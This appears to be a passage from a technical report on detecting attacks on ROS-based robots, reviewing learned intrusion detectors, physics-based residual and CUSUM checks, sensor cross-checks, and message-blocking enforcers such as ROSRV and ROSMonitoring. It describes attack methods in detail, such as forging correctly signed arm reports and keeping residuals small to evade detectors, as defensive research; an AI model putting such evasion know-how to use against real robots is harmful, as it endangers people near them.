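6. A standard clustering method, k-means, divides the points into two groups, and each new sequence takes the label of the nearest group's centre.

The weakest assumption is probably that sequences close in time belong together. This suits long attack sessions, but a two-second attack during normal driving would have normal sequences on both sides, and training would pull the attack towards them.

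The method reached 87.9% accuracy on ROSPaCe, compared with 99.0% on the source data. Boone and Afghah also tested three standard anomaly detectors. The table shows two of them: a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which estimates how probable each sample is, and LODA, a lightweight detector. The last column was calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Method | Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
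|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and Afghah | Labelled source, unlabelled target | 87.9% | 88.8% | 95.4% | About 32% |
| LODA | Normal target data | 88.8% | 99.4% | 88.7% | About 10% |
| GMM | Normal target data | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |

The GMM has the highest accuracy but is useless as a detector. Its recall of 100% means that it had no false negatives, so its equal precision and accuracy give

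$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad FP \times TN = 0.$$

The GMM's precision is below 100%, so $FP$ is not zero, which means $TN$ must be zero. To within rounding, the GMM flagged every sample, and its accuracy is the share of attacks in its test set.

For the transfer method, accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ together determine the share of attacks $\pi$ and the false positive rate:

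$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P} \approx 0.73, \qquad FPR = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P} \approx 0.32.$$

If the test data instead contained 78% attacks, like ROSPaCe as a whole, the same precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 43%. These rates are estimates, and the published F1 score is slightly lower than the precision and recall imply, possibly because the figures are averages. Roughly one in three normal observations would raise an alarm, so the false positive rate would have to be far lower for continuous use on a robot.

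The accuracies are also not directly comparable, because about 95% of the baselines' test set was attacks, while the transfer method's scores imply that its test set had about 73%. LODA seems the better choice if a clean recording of the robot is available, because it raises far fewer false alarms, although it misses more attacks.

The baselines did much worse when trained on a mixture of normal and attack data, with accuracies of 14% to 21%. They probably learned to treat attacks as normal, because attacks make up most of ROSPaCe. Attacks would be rare in most recordings of a working robot, so the baselines might do much better with such data, and the transfer method's large lead over them may not carry over to a real robot.

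The 99.0% on the source data also needs careful interpretation. By the same calculation, about 84% of its test sequences were positive, although only 7% of the samples are attacks. If the researchers built each sequence from 25 randomly ordered samples and counted it as positive when it contained at least one attack, the expected share would be $1 - 0.93^{25}$, or 84%. The paper doesn't describe doing this, but the match suggests that the source test may have been very different from detecting attacks in continuous traffic.

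### How test scores become too high

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information in testing that it would not have in real use. Addresses and timestamps are common causes. If all attacks come from one laptop on a Tuesday afternoon, a model can score well by recognising the laptop's address or the time. Roy and Minu (2026) measured this effect in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, using 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. Excluding man-in-the-middle attacks, one computer had sent 99.5% of the attack flows, and each kind of attack had its own recording period.

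A model trained only on traffic behaviour caught 36% of the man-in-the-middle flows. When the researchers added timestamps, the same kind of model caught 99.5%. The timestamps helped only because the attacks had taken place at particular times, so the improvement would disappear on a new recording. ROSIDS23 has a similar structure, with one attacking computer and a separate session for each attack.

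Splitting a recording at random causes a different kind of leakage. A nine-minute subscriber flood in ROSIDS23 produced about 3,300 flows a minute, many of them probably almost identical. Karamollaoğlu randomly assigned 80% of the flows to training and 20% to testing, so most test flows probably had a close match in the training data. The 98.3% accuracy of a method that only compares each flow with its five nearest neighbours in the training data is consistent with this.

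Roy and Minu compared random splits with splits that kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test set. When the classifier had no addresses or timestamps, random splitting raised the share of attacks caught from 79.7% to 93.7%. With behavioural features alone, however, it lowered precision from 86.8% to 73.4% and also lowered the F1 score. The researchers used only three random splits, and some scores varied by several points between them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

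Grouping the data by flow before dividing it into training and test sets is not always enough. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic, points out that this grouping prevents packets from one flow from appearing in both sets, but that the result still depends on which groups the researcher keeps together. Two flows from the same session may share a host, a network and a task.

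Even with a careful split, a classifier is still tested on the same robot and task it was trained on. It may learn one arm's normal routine and then flag a new product on the line or a different camera. None of the ROS classifiers above was tested on a second robot without retraining. *RoboLSTM-IDS* (Attaullah, 2026), which reports up to 99.62% accuracy for a drone-network detector, notes that an earlier drone detector with 94.2% accuracy generalised poorly to other datasets. For cars, *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Acs and Gazdag, 2026) found that inconsistent experiments and a lack of standard benchmarks make detectors hard to evaluate.

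Roy and Minu recommend keeping whole recordings or devices out of training, removing addresses and absolute times, repeating the test with several random splits and several kinds of model, and reporting recall for each attack. A sensible approach for a delivery robot would be to train on several days' recordings and test on a different day, with a new route and a different attacking computer. Adding a second robot of the same model would make the test stronger.

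### Transformers, graph networks and language models

Newer models can use more context than a single flow. *Temporal Windowed and Internal Feature (TWIF) Transformer for Attack Detection in Robotics* (Yolaçan and Zaim, 2026) uses a transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of a sequence are relevant to each other. The model's accuracy was 93.4% on subscriber floods but only 73.2% on replay attacks, in which the attacker resends genuine messages recorded earlier. A model that detects floods well may therefore still miss quieter attacks. More datasets are becoming available, such as *NAVBOT25*, which covers unauthorised publishing and topic flooding on a physical TurtleBot3 running ROS 1.

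Graph neural networks analyse the connections between computers. In one common design, each computer is a point in a graph and each flow is a link, and the model combines a link's features with those of its neighbours. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes several such detectors for office networks and connected devices. The approach could suit ROS well, because a velocity command from a computer that also receives the planned path is less suspicious than the same command from a computer with no other connections.

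There is still little evidence on graph-based detection for robots. The *Anomaly detection* page of VALU3S, the project behind the ROSIDS23 laboratory, lists a graph-based detector but gives no results. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) applies graph networks to attacks on cars in which a false sender replaces a genuine one. The same kind of attack on a robot defeats simple timing tests on `cmd_vel`.

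Language models may be more useful for understanding the node graph than for classifying packets. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) asked several models which nodes exchange messages in three ROS 2 systems. Mean accuracy was 98.22%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. This suggests that a language model could help an administrator review a list of permitted connections, although the study did not include attacks. *From Description to Detection* (2025) uses language models to detect denial of service in 5G mobile networks, partly because conventional detectors can need a lot of training data. On a robot, a language model would probably be too slow to check 20 velocity commands a second, but it could examine a new node or an alarm that a faster detector has raised.

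## Checking sensor readings and commands against physics

A false odometry message can arrive on time, from a permitted node and in packets of the usual size, so graph rules, timing tests, most traffic classifiers and SROS2 would accept it. A digital signature shows which participant sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading is true. To detect a false reading, a monitor has to compare it with something else, such as the robot's last command, another sensor or the current task.

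### Correctly signed but false

Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, exploited this gap on a Franka Emika robot arm running ROS 2 Humble. They assumed the attacker already had malicious code on the robot's computer with ordinary user rights, for example from a third-party software container. The code altered messages inside the sending program before SROS2 signed and encrypted them, so the attacker needed no keys. The arm then made unauthorised movements while its outgoing reports came from a simulation of the task it was supposed to do.

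The researchers ran a pick-and-place task 100 times with SROS2 and 100 times without. In every run, the arm carried out the unauthorised actions while the operator's display showed the normal task. The forged messages added only a few milliseconds of jitter to a stream with 33 ms between messages, and none went missing, so a timing test would probably not have detected them.

Shen and colleagues also built four checks on the content of the arm's reports and ran the attack 100 times against each. The table shows the share of attacks each check flagged, calculated from their results. The middle column is for unprocessed simulator output, and the last is for a forgery that also imitated the small vibrations of a real arm.

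| Check | Simulator output flagged | Full forgery flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and effort stay within the ranges in normal recordings | 3% | 2% |
| Reported speed matches the change in position | 89% | 0% |
| Small movements of the joints are related as on a real arm | 95% | 5% |
| Readings vary over time as on a real arm | 87% | 13% |

Three of the four checks work well against a crude forgery, but none works against a careful one. Together, the four would have caught at most 20% of the full forgeries, even if no two had flagged the same attack. Comparing the arm's intended commands with its reported motion would probably not have helped either, because the simulation followed those commands. The paper gives no false positive rates, so it is unclear how usable the checks would be in normal operation.

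One proposal is to have a secure chip at the sensor, which the robot's other software cannot alter, sign each reading along with a counter that prevents replays. This would stop malicious code from forging readings later on, but not an attacker who deceives the sensor itself, because the chip would sign the false reading.

### From prediction to alarm

A robot's motion depends on its commands and on physical laws. In a survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong use "physical invariant" to mean a property that always holds because of those laws. A detector can use a physical invariant in four steps.

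1. **Predict.** A model calculates the robot's next state from its current state and the last command. For a two-wheeled robot at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$, forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, the simplest model over a short time $\Delta t$ is

$$x' = x + v\,\Delta t\cos\theta, \qquad y' = y + v\,\Delta t\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega\,\Delta t.$$

2. **Subtract.** The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, $r(t) = y_{measured}(t) - y_{predicted}(t)$.
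3. **Accumulate.** A single large residual may come from a bump in the floor, so the detector adds up residuals over time. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, does this with

$$S(t) = \max(0,\ S(t-1) + |r(t)| - b).$$

4. **Raise an alarm** when $S(t)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The allowance $b$ cancels the ordinary error of the model and the sensor. It should be a little larger than the average $|r|$ in normal driving, so that $S$ keeps falling back to zero.

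Suppose the delivery robot is told to drive at a steady 0.50 m/s and reports its speed on `odom` 20 times a second. The average residual is about 0.01 m/s, and the administrator sets $b$ = 0.02 and $\tau$ = 0.10. At reading 2, a wheel catches on a door sill. From reading 6 on, an attacker makes the odometry overstate the speed by about 0.05 m/s. All the numbers are invented.

| Reading | Reported speed (m/s) | Residual size | $S$ | Event |
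|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Door sill |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.03 | |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 | |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Attack begins |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.07 | |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.09 | |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Alarm |

The alarm comes 0.15 seconds after the first false reading, when the robot's position estimate is wrong by about a centimetre. A limit on single readings could not have separated the attack from the door sill, because the sill produced a residual as large as any in the attack.

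If the attack produces a constant residual of size $a$, the alarm comes at false reading number

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{\tau}{a-b} \right\rfloor + 1, \qquad a > b.$$

A shift of 0.05 m/s triggers an alarm after four readings, and a shift of 0.03 m/s after eleven. A constant shift of 0.02 m/s never triggers one, although it would put the position estimate out by 1.2 metres a minute. A lower $b$ would let smaller shifts trigger the alarm, but with $b$ = 0.005, the ordinary error of 0.01 m/s would cause a false alarm after about a second.

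If an attacker shifts the reported position by 7 cm and the model starts each prediction from the last reported position, only the residual at the moment of the shift is large, because every later prediction starts from the shifted position. To keep detecting the shift, the detector needs an independent estimate of the position, for example from another sensor.

The detector also has to read commands from the right topic. If a rogue node publishes on `smoothed_cmd_vel` and the model uses the latest command on that topic, the robot moves as predicted and the residual stays near zero. If the model instead uses `cmd_vel`, which the attacker has not changed, the robot's motion departs from the prediction. The model then has to include the velocity smoother, which changes the speeds for legitimate reasons.

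### Control invariants and SAVIOR

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this method to 11 drones and ground rovers, some real and some simulated. The vehicles ran the autopilot programs ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi rather than ROS. The researchers fitted a linear model to recordings of each vehicle's missions and called it a control invariant because it covers the control software as well as the physics. For one quadrotor, about five missions were enough to fit the model.

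The check ran inside each autopilot's main control loop. It averaged the squared residuals over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle, then reset to zero. It raised no alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle and detected every attack, in 0.2 seconds on average. It slowed the control program by less than 2.3%.

Twenty missions without a false alarm are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If missions are independent, a detector that raises a false alarm in 14% of them would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row without one. Pooling all 220 missions lowers this upper bound on the false alarm rate from 14% to about 1.4% per mission, but only if the 11 vehicles have the same rate.

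The model is also specific to one vehicle and its software. When Choi and colleagues used a model of a quadrotor running PX4 to predict the behavior of the same type of quadrotor running ArduPilot, the errors were large even without an attack. They note that a change in payload also changes the model, and suggest preparing one for each configuration. A delivery robot would therefore need at least two models, one for driving empty and one for driving with a heavy parcel.

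Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, changed two parts of this design. They replaced the linear model with the standard nonlinear equations for a drone or a car, and the windows with the cumulative-sum rule. A window that resets also discards evidence, so an attack that begins shortly before a reset has to build up its error again. To fit the unknown parameters $P$, such as the drone's thrust and drag factors, they minimised

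$$\sum_t \left(H_t(P, U_t) - Y_t\right)^2,$$

where $U_t$ is the recorded command, $Y_t$ the recorded measurement and $H_t$ the model's prediction. During operation, an extended Kalman filter combines the model's prediction with the noisy measurements.

They tested SAVIOR on an Intel Aero drone running PX4 and a model car running ROS 1. On the drone, it detected nearly all attacks with a false positive rate below 2%. The researchers' version of Choi and colleagues' method, with a three-second window, had a false positive rate of about 40% when set to detect nearly all attacks. The car gave similar results. The earlier test of Choi and colleagues' method, which found no false alarms, used different attacks and thresholds, so the two results are compatible, but they show how much a method's false alarm rate can depend on the test.

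In one test, the car followed a line on the floor while a malicious node published false images on the camera topic faster than the real camera did. The false images made the line appear half a metre from its true position. SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. A graph rule or a timing test should also catch this attack, but only the physical check would still work if the camera's own node sent the false images.

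Quinonez and colleagues found that SAVIOR used about 5.4% of the drone's processor time and 2.3% of the car's. Wind was a bigger problem than processor use. In simulation, a gust caused false alarms because the model didn't include wind, and adding a wind sensor's readings to the model helped avoid them. A wet floor or a ramp could also cause false alarms on a warehouse robot, which may have no sensor that measures either.

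Both detectors can miss attacks that keep the residuals small. In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) made a real drone and a real rover crash or miss their targets without triggering a detector based on control models. Abdo, Malek and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to exploit any error in a model's predictions.

### Comparing sensors with each other

Many robots measure the same motion in several ways. If the odometry shows that the delivery robot drove 0.5 metres towards a wall in one second, the laser scanner's distance to that wall should fall by about 0.5 metres. If it falls by only 0.3 metres, either a reading is false or the wheels slipped.

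The obvious way to find the false sensor is a majority vote, but this fails if the attacker controls two sensors out of three and makes them agree. It also fails if the attacker changes the wheel commands, because all three sensors then correctly report the wrong motion. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, avoided voting by combining the sensors with a model of the robot. Their detector works as follows:

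1. It considers several hypotheses about which sensors are false. Three sensors give seven possibilities, from none to any two.
2. For each hypothesis, it uses only the trusted sensors to estimate how the robot moved and which wheel commands would have caused that motion.
3. It compares those commands with the planned ones. A difference suggests an attack on the wheels.
4. It compares the remaining sensors with the estimated motion. A difference suggests an attack on those sensors.
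5. It selects the hypothesis that best fits the predictions, even if that hypothesis trusts only one sensor.

The detector then has to decide whether a difference is larger than noise. If $\hat{d}$ is the estimated change to the readings or commands and $P$ is the covariance of its error, the test is

$$\hat{d}^{\,T} P^{-1} \hat{d} \ge \chi^2_p(\alpha),$$

where $\chi^2_p(\alpha)$ is a value that noise alone exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and $p$ is how many numbers $\hat{d}$ contains. For the wheels, $p$ is 2. The technical supplement *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018) explains why the detector tests both wheels together. The errors in the two estimates are correlated, so a joint test can detect an attack that separate tests miss, but it cannot identify the affected wheel.

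The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for the wheels and required three positive results out of six before an alarm. If the results were independent, noise would meet that condition only about 0.2% of the time. The paper does not give this figure, and real errors are not independent, since a wheel that slips for half a second affects several results in a row.

The detector was tested on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot running embedded Linux, with wheel encoders, a laser scanner and an indoor positioning system. It detected all 11 attack scenarios, including three in which two sensors gave false readings at once. It detected a 7 cm shift in the reported position after 0.30 seconds, a false wheel-encoder reading after 0.43 seconds and a jammed wheel after 0.76 seconds. Across all time steps, the false positive rate averaged 0.86% and the false negative rate 0.97%.

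These are good results for a very slow robot. The Khepera drove at about 0.05 m/s, so it moved 2 cm in 0.4 seconds, while a warehouse robot at 1 m/s would move 40 cm. The indoor positioning system used motion capture, a much better reference than most robots have. In *RoboADS*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2018) extended the tests to a second type of mobile robot and again reported effective detection with small delays.

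Cross-checks need at least one sensor that the attacker doesn't control. For the Khepera tests, Guo and colleagues assumed that each sensor's software ran in isolation and that the planner was secure. In ROS, the camera, scanner and odometry nodes often run on one computer under one user account. If malicious code on that computer can alter all three topics, as similar code altered the Franka arm's reports, the topics are not independent evidence. A ceiling camera or a scale under the loading bay, connected to another computer, would be a better reference.

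### Learning normal combinations of readings

Some sensor readings are hard to describe with equations. A laser scanner, for example, returns hundreds of distances that depend on the shape of the room. An autoencoder can learn which combinations of distances are normal, as it can with callback times, and its reconstruction error then replaces the residual.

Rivera, Lagraa and colleagues (2019), in *Auto-encoding Robot State against Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, trained an autoencoder on normal scans from small, wheeled Kobuki robots running ROS 1 in a simulated house. Each scan contained 720 distances, and the scanner made six scans a second. The autoencoder processed the last 10, 20 and 100 scans separately so that it could react quickly to large changes and still detect slow ones. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction error was more than three standard deviations from its normal mean.

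The researchers then made ten kinds of changes to recordings from both the house and a maze that was not in the training data. They ran each test on four versions of the network, which compressed the scans by different amounts. The detector caught 59 of the 80 attacks, after an average of about 20 scans (3.3 seconds). The version with the least compression did best.

| Change to the scans | Runs detected with least compression | Delay |
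|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole scan | 2 of 2 | 0.8 s |
| Shift every distance by 5 cm | 2 of 2 | 3.3 s |
| Change every distance by 10% | 2 of 2 | 4.2 s |
| Alter the scan very gradually | 2 of 2 | 14 to 15 s |
| Repeat the last scan with added noise | 0 of 2 | Never |

This version detected 18 of 20 attacks, a sequence detection rate of 90%. The paper also reports a true positive rate of 99% and a false negative rate of 10%, but under the usual definitions these rates must add up to 100%. The paper reports no false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the detector would raise too many false alarms for continuous use.

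None of the four versions of the neural network detected the repeated scan, because a stationary robot also produces nearly identical scans. Rivera and colleagues suggest adding another source of information. If the wheel readings show motion while the scan stays the same, one of the two must be wrong, so a simple cross-check would detect the repeated scan.

The reconstruction error returned to normal once false scans had filled the network's memory, so an alarm that switches off when the error falls would stop while the attack continued. After the first detection, the robot has to treat the scanner as unreliable until someone has checked it.

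### How the detectors compare

The table summarises the tests. The false alarm figures are not directly comparable, because some count individual time steps and others whole missions.

| Detector | Robot and software | Attacks detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Khepera, embedded Linux | All 11 scenarios | 0.86% of time steps | 0.2 to 0.8 s |
| Choi and colleagues | 11 drones and rovers, drone autopilots | All | None in 20 missions per vehicle | 0.2 s on average |
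| Quinonez and colleagues | Drone on PX4, model car on ROS 1 | Nearly all | Below 2% on the drone | 0.1 to 0.2 s in two examples |
| Rivera and colleagues | Simulated Kobuki, ROS 1 | 18 of 20 with the best setting | Not reported | Up to 15 s |

SAVIOR is probably the best starting point for a ROS robot because its code is public and part of it already ran on ROS. It would still need porting to ROS 2, and the administrator would have to fit a new model.

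Recent work has added more learned detectors than physical models. Nissan and Aktar (2025), in *Detection of Anomalous Behavior in Robot Systems Based on Machine Learning*, compared several and found that the best choice depended on the robot and that autoencoders were particularly strong on complex anomalies. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Robots via Mahalanobis SVDD* (2025) combines a learned boundary around normal data with a reconstruction step like an autoencoder's. It targets faults and collisions rather than attacks. Good results on faults may not carry over to attacks, because an attacker can adapt to the detector. The forged arm reports of 2026 are the clearest example of such adaptation.

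### Limits on speed, space and task

A monitor can also check a command before the robot carries it out. In *SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) recommend checking at every interface who may communicate, what they may send and whether it is within safe bounds. They also recommend that robots validate sensor data before planning and have hard limits at the control level.

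A fixed speed limit is the simplest of these checks. It belongs as close to the motors as possible, because a rogue node that publishes on `smoothed_cmd_vel` bypasses any limit set in the velocity smoother.

A better limit depends on the free space ahead. If the robot takes a time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, it can stop within a distance $d$ only if

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

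If a robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, brakes at 1 m/s² and is half a metre from an obstacle, a command of 0.8 m/s passes the check because the robot can stop in 0.40 metres. A command of 1.0 m/s fails because the robot would need 0.60 metres, even if its general speed limit is 1.5 m/s.

To check a workspace limit, the monitor uses the motion model to predict where a command will take the robot in the next second or two, and raises an alarm if the route enters a forbidden area. On an arm, it can do the same for each joint and for the volume in which the gripper may move. These checks depend on accurate readings, so an attacker who shifts the position estimate by a metre also shifts the forbidden area by a metre relative to the real room.

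The monitor can also compare the command with the task. If the robot has no active goal, any nonzero speed is suspicious unless a person is driving it manually. If it has a goal, the command should roughly follow the planned path. On a straight path, a command to turn at 0.5 rad/s for one second would point the robot about 29 degrees off the path. The Nav2 controller may issue the same command to avoid a person, so the check needs some tolerance or access to the obstacle data that justified the turn.

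Knowing the robot's task also makes sensor data harder to forge. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, an attacker changed a rover's heading reading to +30, 0 and then −30 degrees while the rover was supposed to drive straight. The changes were controlled rather than random, but they did not fit the rover's mission, and the residuals were large enough to reveal the attack.

| Check | What it stops on the delivery robot | Harmful command that passes | Typical false alarm |
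|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 3 m/s from a faulty or malicious node | 0.5 m/s towards a person | A new task that needs a higher speed |
| Stopping distance | Driving fast towards a visible obstacle | Driving towards stairs that the scanner misses | A hanging plastic curtain |
| Workspace limit | Entering a forbidden aisle | Blocking a fire exit inside the permitted area | An error in the position estimate |
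| Agreement with the path | A turn away from the route | Following a path to a malicious goal | Avoiding a person |
| Agreement with the assigned job | A goal that nobody assigned | A false job from a hijacked dispatch system | A technician sends a test goal |

### Why a harmful command can look normal

A physical model describes which motions a robot can make but not which are wanted. A command to drive at 0.5 m/s has the same form whether the robot is heading for a shelf or an open loading dock. If the robot obeys, its sensors agree with the command and with each other, so the residual stays near zero.

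In the navigation attack on the TIAGo, the hijacked `recorder` node sent a goal, not a velocity. Nav2 would plan a sensible route to the restricted zone and produce smooth, moderate commands to follow it. Those commands would pass a speed check and a stopping-distance check. They would also pass a comparison with the planned path, because that path leads to the restricted zone. To detect the attack from message content alone, the monitor would need a map of restricted zones or a list of assigned jobs.

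The list of legitimate destinations has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a dispatch server that signs each job. Compiling this list is practical for a delivery robot that visits 40 known shelves. It is much harder for a robot that takes spoken requests from anyone in the building, because almost any destination could be legitimate.

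## Blocking messages with a policy enforcer between nodes

A speed limit or a list of permitted destinations protects a robot only if the check happens before the command takes effect. Most monitors described so far receive a copy of each message while the original continues to its subscriber. RIPS works this way, so the rogue node on the TIAGo still received about six camera frames before RIPS switched the camera off. Every message has to pass through a policy enforcer before it reaches its subscriber, and the enforcer can forward, change or drop it.

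An enforcer can stop even the first false command, but it has drawbacks that a monitor avoids. The check delays every message, and a false positive blocks a genuine command instead of just raising an alarm. If the enforcer crashes, messages stop arriving on the topic. If the wheel controller reads that topic, the robot would brake after the controller's 0.5-second timeout, which is acceptable for a delivery robot on a flat floor. Losing messages would be much worse for a drone, or on a topic that carries emergency stops, so stop commands need a route that doesn't depend on the enforcer.

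### Ways to insert an enforcer

ROS nodes connect to each other directly, so an enforcer has to redirect or intercept their traffic. The simplest way is to rename a topic. On the delivery robot, the administrator could make the velocity smoother publish on `smoothed_cmd_vel_mon`. A checking node would subscribe to that topic and republish the permitted commands on `smoothed_cmd_vel`, which the wheel controller subscribes to. Neither the smoother nor the wheel controller needs new code, because ROS can rename topics when it launches a node.

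Renaming alone doesn't stop a rogue node that publishes directly on `smoothed_cmd_vel`. The administrator could instead rename the topic that the wheel controller reads, so that commands on the usual topic go through the check, but an attacker who reads the node graph would soon find the new name. SROS2 access control can prevent this if it lets only the checking node publish on the wheel controller's topic. The checking node then becomes a valuable target, since whoever controls it can send any command.

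| Place | Example | ROS version | How an attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking node on a renamed topic | ROSMonitoring | ROS 1 and ROS 2 | Publish directly on the topic that the receiver reads |
| Stand-in for the master | ROSRV | ROS 1 | Connect to a node without asking the master |
| Network switch | ROS-Defender | ROS 1 | Attack from the computer that runs the target node |
| Operating system's kernel | ROS-FM | ROS 1 and ROS 2 | Use shared memory, which produces no packets to filter |

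An enforcer in the kernel can control which programs exchange data, rather than working on packets. *Privaros* (2020), a system for delivery drones, does this with the operating system's access control. For example, a policy can require camera images to pass through a blurring program before they reach the navigation program. The kernel alone can't reroute the images, because the navigation program subscribes to the camera's topic and not to the blurring program's. Privaros therefore also changes ROS so that it can close one connection and open another. Two programs can communicate only if both ROS and the kernel allow it.

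### ROSRV: standing in for the master

Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014), in *ROSRV*, built an enforcer for ROS 1 that needs no changes to ROS or to the robot's own programs. It works as follows:

1. The real master moves to a hidden port, and a firewall blocks access to it from everything except a new program called RVMaster.
2. RVMaster listens on the master's usual port, so nodes register with it as they normally would.
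3. When a subscriber asks who publishes on a topic, RVMaster gives it the address of a monitor node instead of the publisher's.
4. The monitor connects to the real publisher, checks each message and forwards the ones that pass.

The test robot was a LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. The researchers wrote a safety rule to prevent this. When a joint position arrives, the rule records whether the gun's tilt is above −0.45, the limit for a safe shot. When a trigger message arrives, the rule drops it unless the last recorded position was safe. The rule starts in the unsafe state, so the gun can't fire before the first position arrives. But the rule doesn't check how old the last position is. If the position messages stop while the gun is in a safe pose, the rule keeps permitting shots no matter where the gun points afterward.

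ROSRV generates a C++ monitor from each rule, with one callback function per event. The rule's variables refer directly to fields in the message, so a rule can change a message as well as drop it. Rules can also describe sequences of events, for instance with regular expressions or temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else.

A separate access-control file lists which computers may create a node with a given name, publish or subscribe on a topic, or send commands such as shutting down another node. In the LandShark's file, only the operator's computers may publish on the trigger topic. RVMaster identifies computers by network address because nodes choose their own names. In a demonstration, attacking nodes on a second computer could not publish on a protected topic, shut down another node or pose as an existing one. An attacker on a trusted computer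 would have a trusted address, so Huang and colleagues suggest running nodes that don't trust each other on separate virtual machines.

ROSRV's monitors delayed messages by a few milliseconds in a system with more than ten nodes. They all run in one process, which could become a bottleneck on a larger robot and is also a new single point of failure. Ordinary ROS 1 nodes that have already connected can keep exchanging messages if the master crashes, but a crash of ROSRV's monitor process would cut off all the traffic that passes through it.

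### A speed limit near people

Suppose a ROS 1 version of the delivery robot is allowed to drive at up to 0.8 m/s, or up to 0.3 m/s when a person is within two metres. A separate node publishes the distance to the nearest person. The example rule below uses ROSRV's format but is not from the paper.

```
slowNearPeople() {
  double distance = 0.0;
  ros::Time updated;

  event person(double D) /nearest_person std_msgs/Float64
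      '{data:D}' {
    distance = D;
    updated = ros::Time::now();
  }

  event drive(double V, double W) /smoothed_cmd_vel
      geometry_msgs/Twist '{linear:{x:V}, angular:{z:W}}' {
    bool clear = distance > 2.0 &&
        ros::Time::now() - updated < ros::Duration(0.5);
    if (!clear && fabs(V) > 0.3) {
      double scale = 0.3 / fabs(V);
      V = V * scale;
      W = W * scale;
    }
  }
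}
```

The `person` event stores each new distance and the time it arrived. The `drive` event runs for every velocity command. It treats the path as clear only if the last distance was more than two metres and arrived within the past half second. Otherwise, it reduces any forward or backward speed above 0.3 m/s.

| Commanded speed and turning rate | Last distance | Age of the distance | Forwarded command |
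|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s, 0.4 rad/s | 3.5 m | 0.1 s | Unchanged |
| 0.8 m/s, 0.4 rad/s | 1.8 m | 0.1 s | 0.3 m/s, 0.15 rad/s |
| 0.2 m/s, 0.4 rad/s | 1.8 m | 0.1 s | Unchanged |
| 0.8 m/s, 0.4 rad/s | 3.5 m | 0.9 s | 0.3 m/s, 0.15 rad/s |

The rule scales the turning rate along with the speed to keep the robot on its planned curve. The radius of the curve is the speed divided by the turning rate, or 2 metres for the original command. If the rule reduced only the speed, the radius would shrink to 0.75 metres and the robot might turn into the person it was supposed to avoid.

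Changing the command also works better here than dropping it. If the enforcer dropped every command above 0.3 m/s, the wheel controller would keep following the last command it received until its timeout expired. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the robot would travel another 40 cm at 0.8 m/s and then stop, although the rule only required it to slow down.

The rule doesn't limit how fast the robot spins on the spot. It also uses the published distance without checking it, so a rogue node that publishes "10 metres" on `/nearest_person` can switch the limit off. The access file therefore has to restrict who may publish there. Because the rule acts after the velocity smoother, the command can fall from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s in one step. Moving the rule ahead of the smoother would make the braking gentler but the limit easier to bypass.

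### ROSMonitoring: renaming topics

Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) note in *ROSMonitoring* that the latest version of ROSRV ran only on a ROS 1 release whose support had ended in 2014. They built a replacement that renames topics and leaves the ROS master unchanged.

The administrator writes a configuration file that specifies the name and message type of each topic, the node to redirect, and whether the monitor should log or filter messages. A script then adds the new topic names to the robot's launch files and generates the monitor, a Python node. For each message, the monitor sends a text version to a separate program called the oracle, which checks it against the rules and returns a verdict. If the message breaks a rule, a filtering monitor drops it, while a logging monitor can only publish a warning. Because the oracle is separate, administrators can change the rule language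 without changing the monitor.

In a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, the researchers used the filter to prevent fast turns that could tip the rover over. This line covers forward driving:

```
forward_speed matches {topic:'wheels_control', direction:'forward',
  speed:val} with val <= 15;
```

Similar lines permit reversing at up to 15 and turning at up to 10, in the simulation's units. The monitor drops any message on the topic that matches none of the four lines. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks kinds of commands that nobody anticipated.

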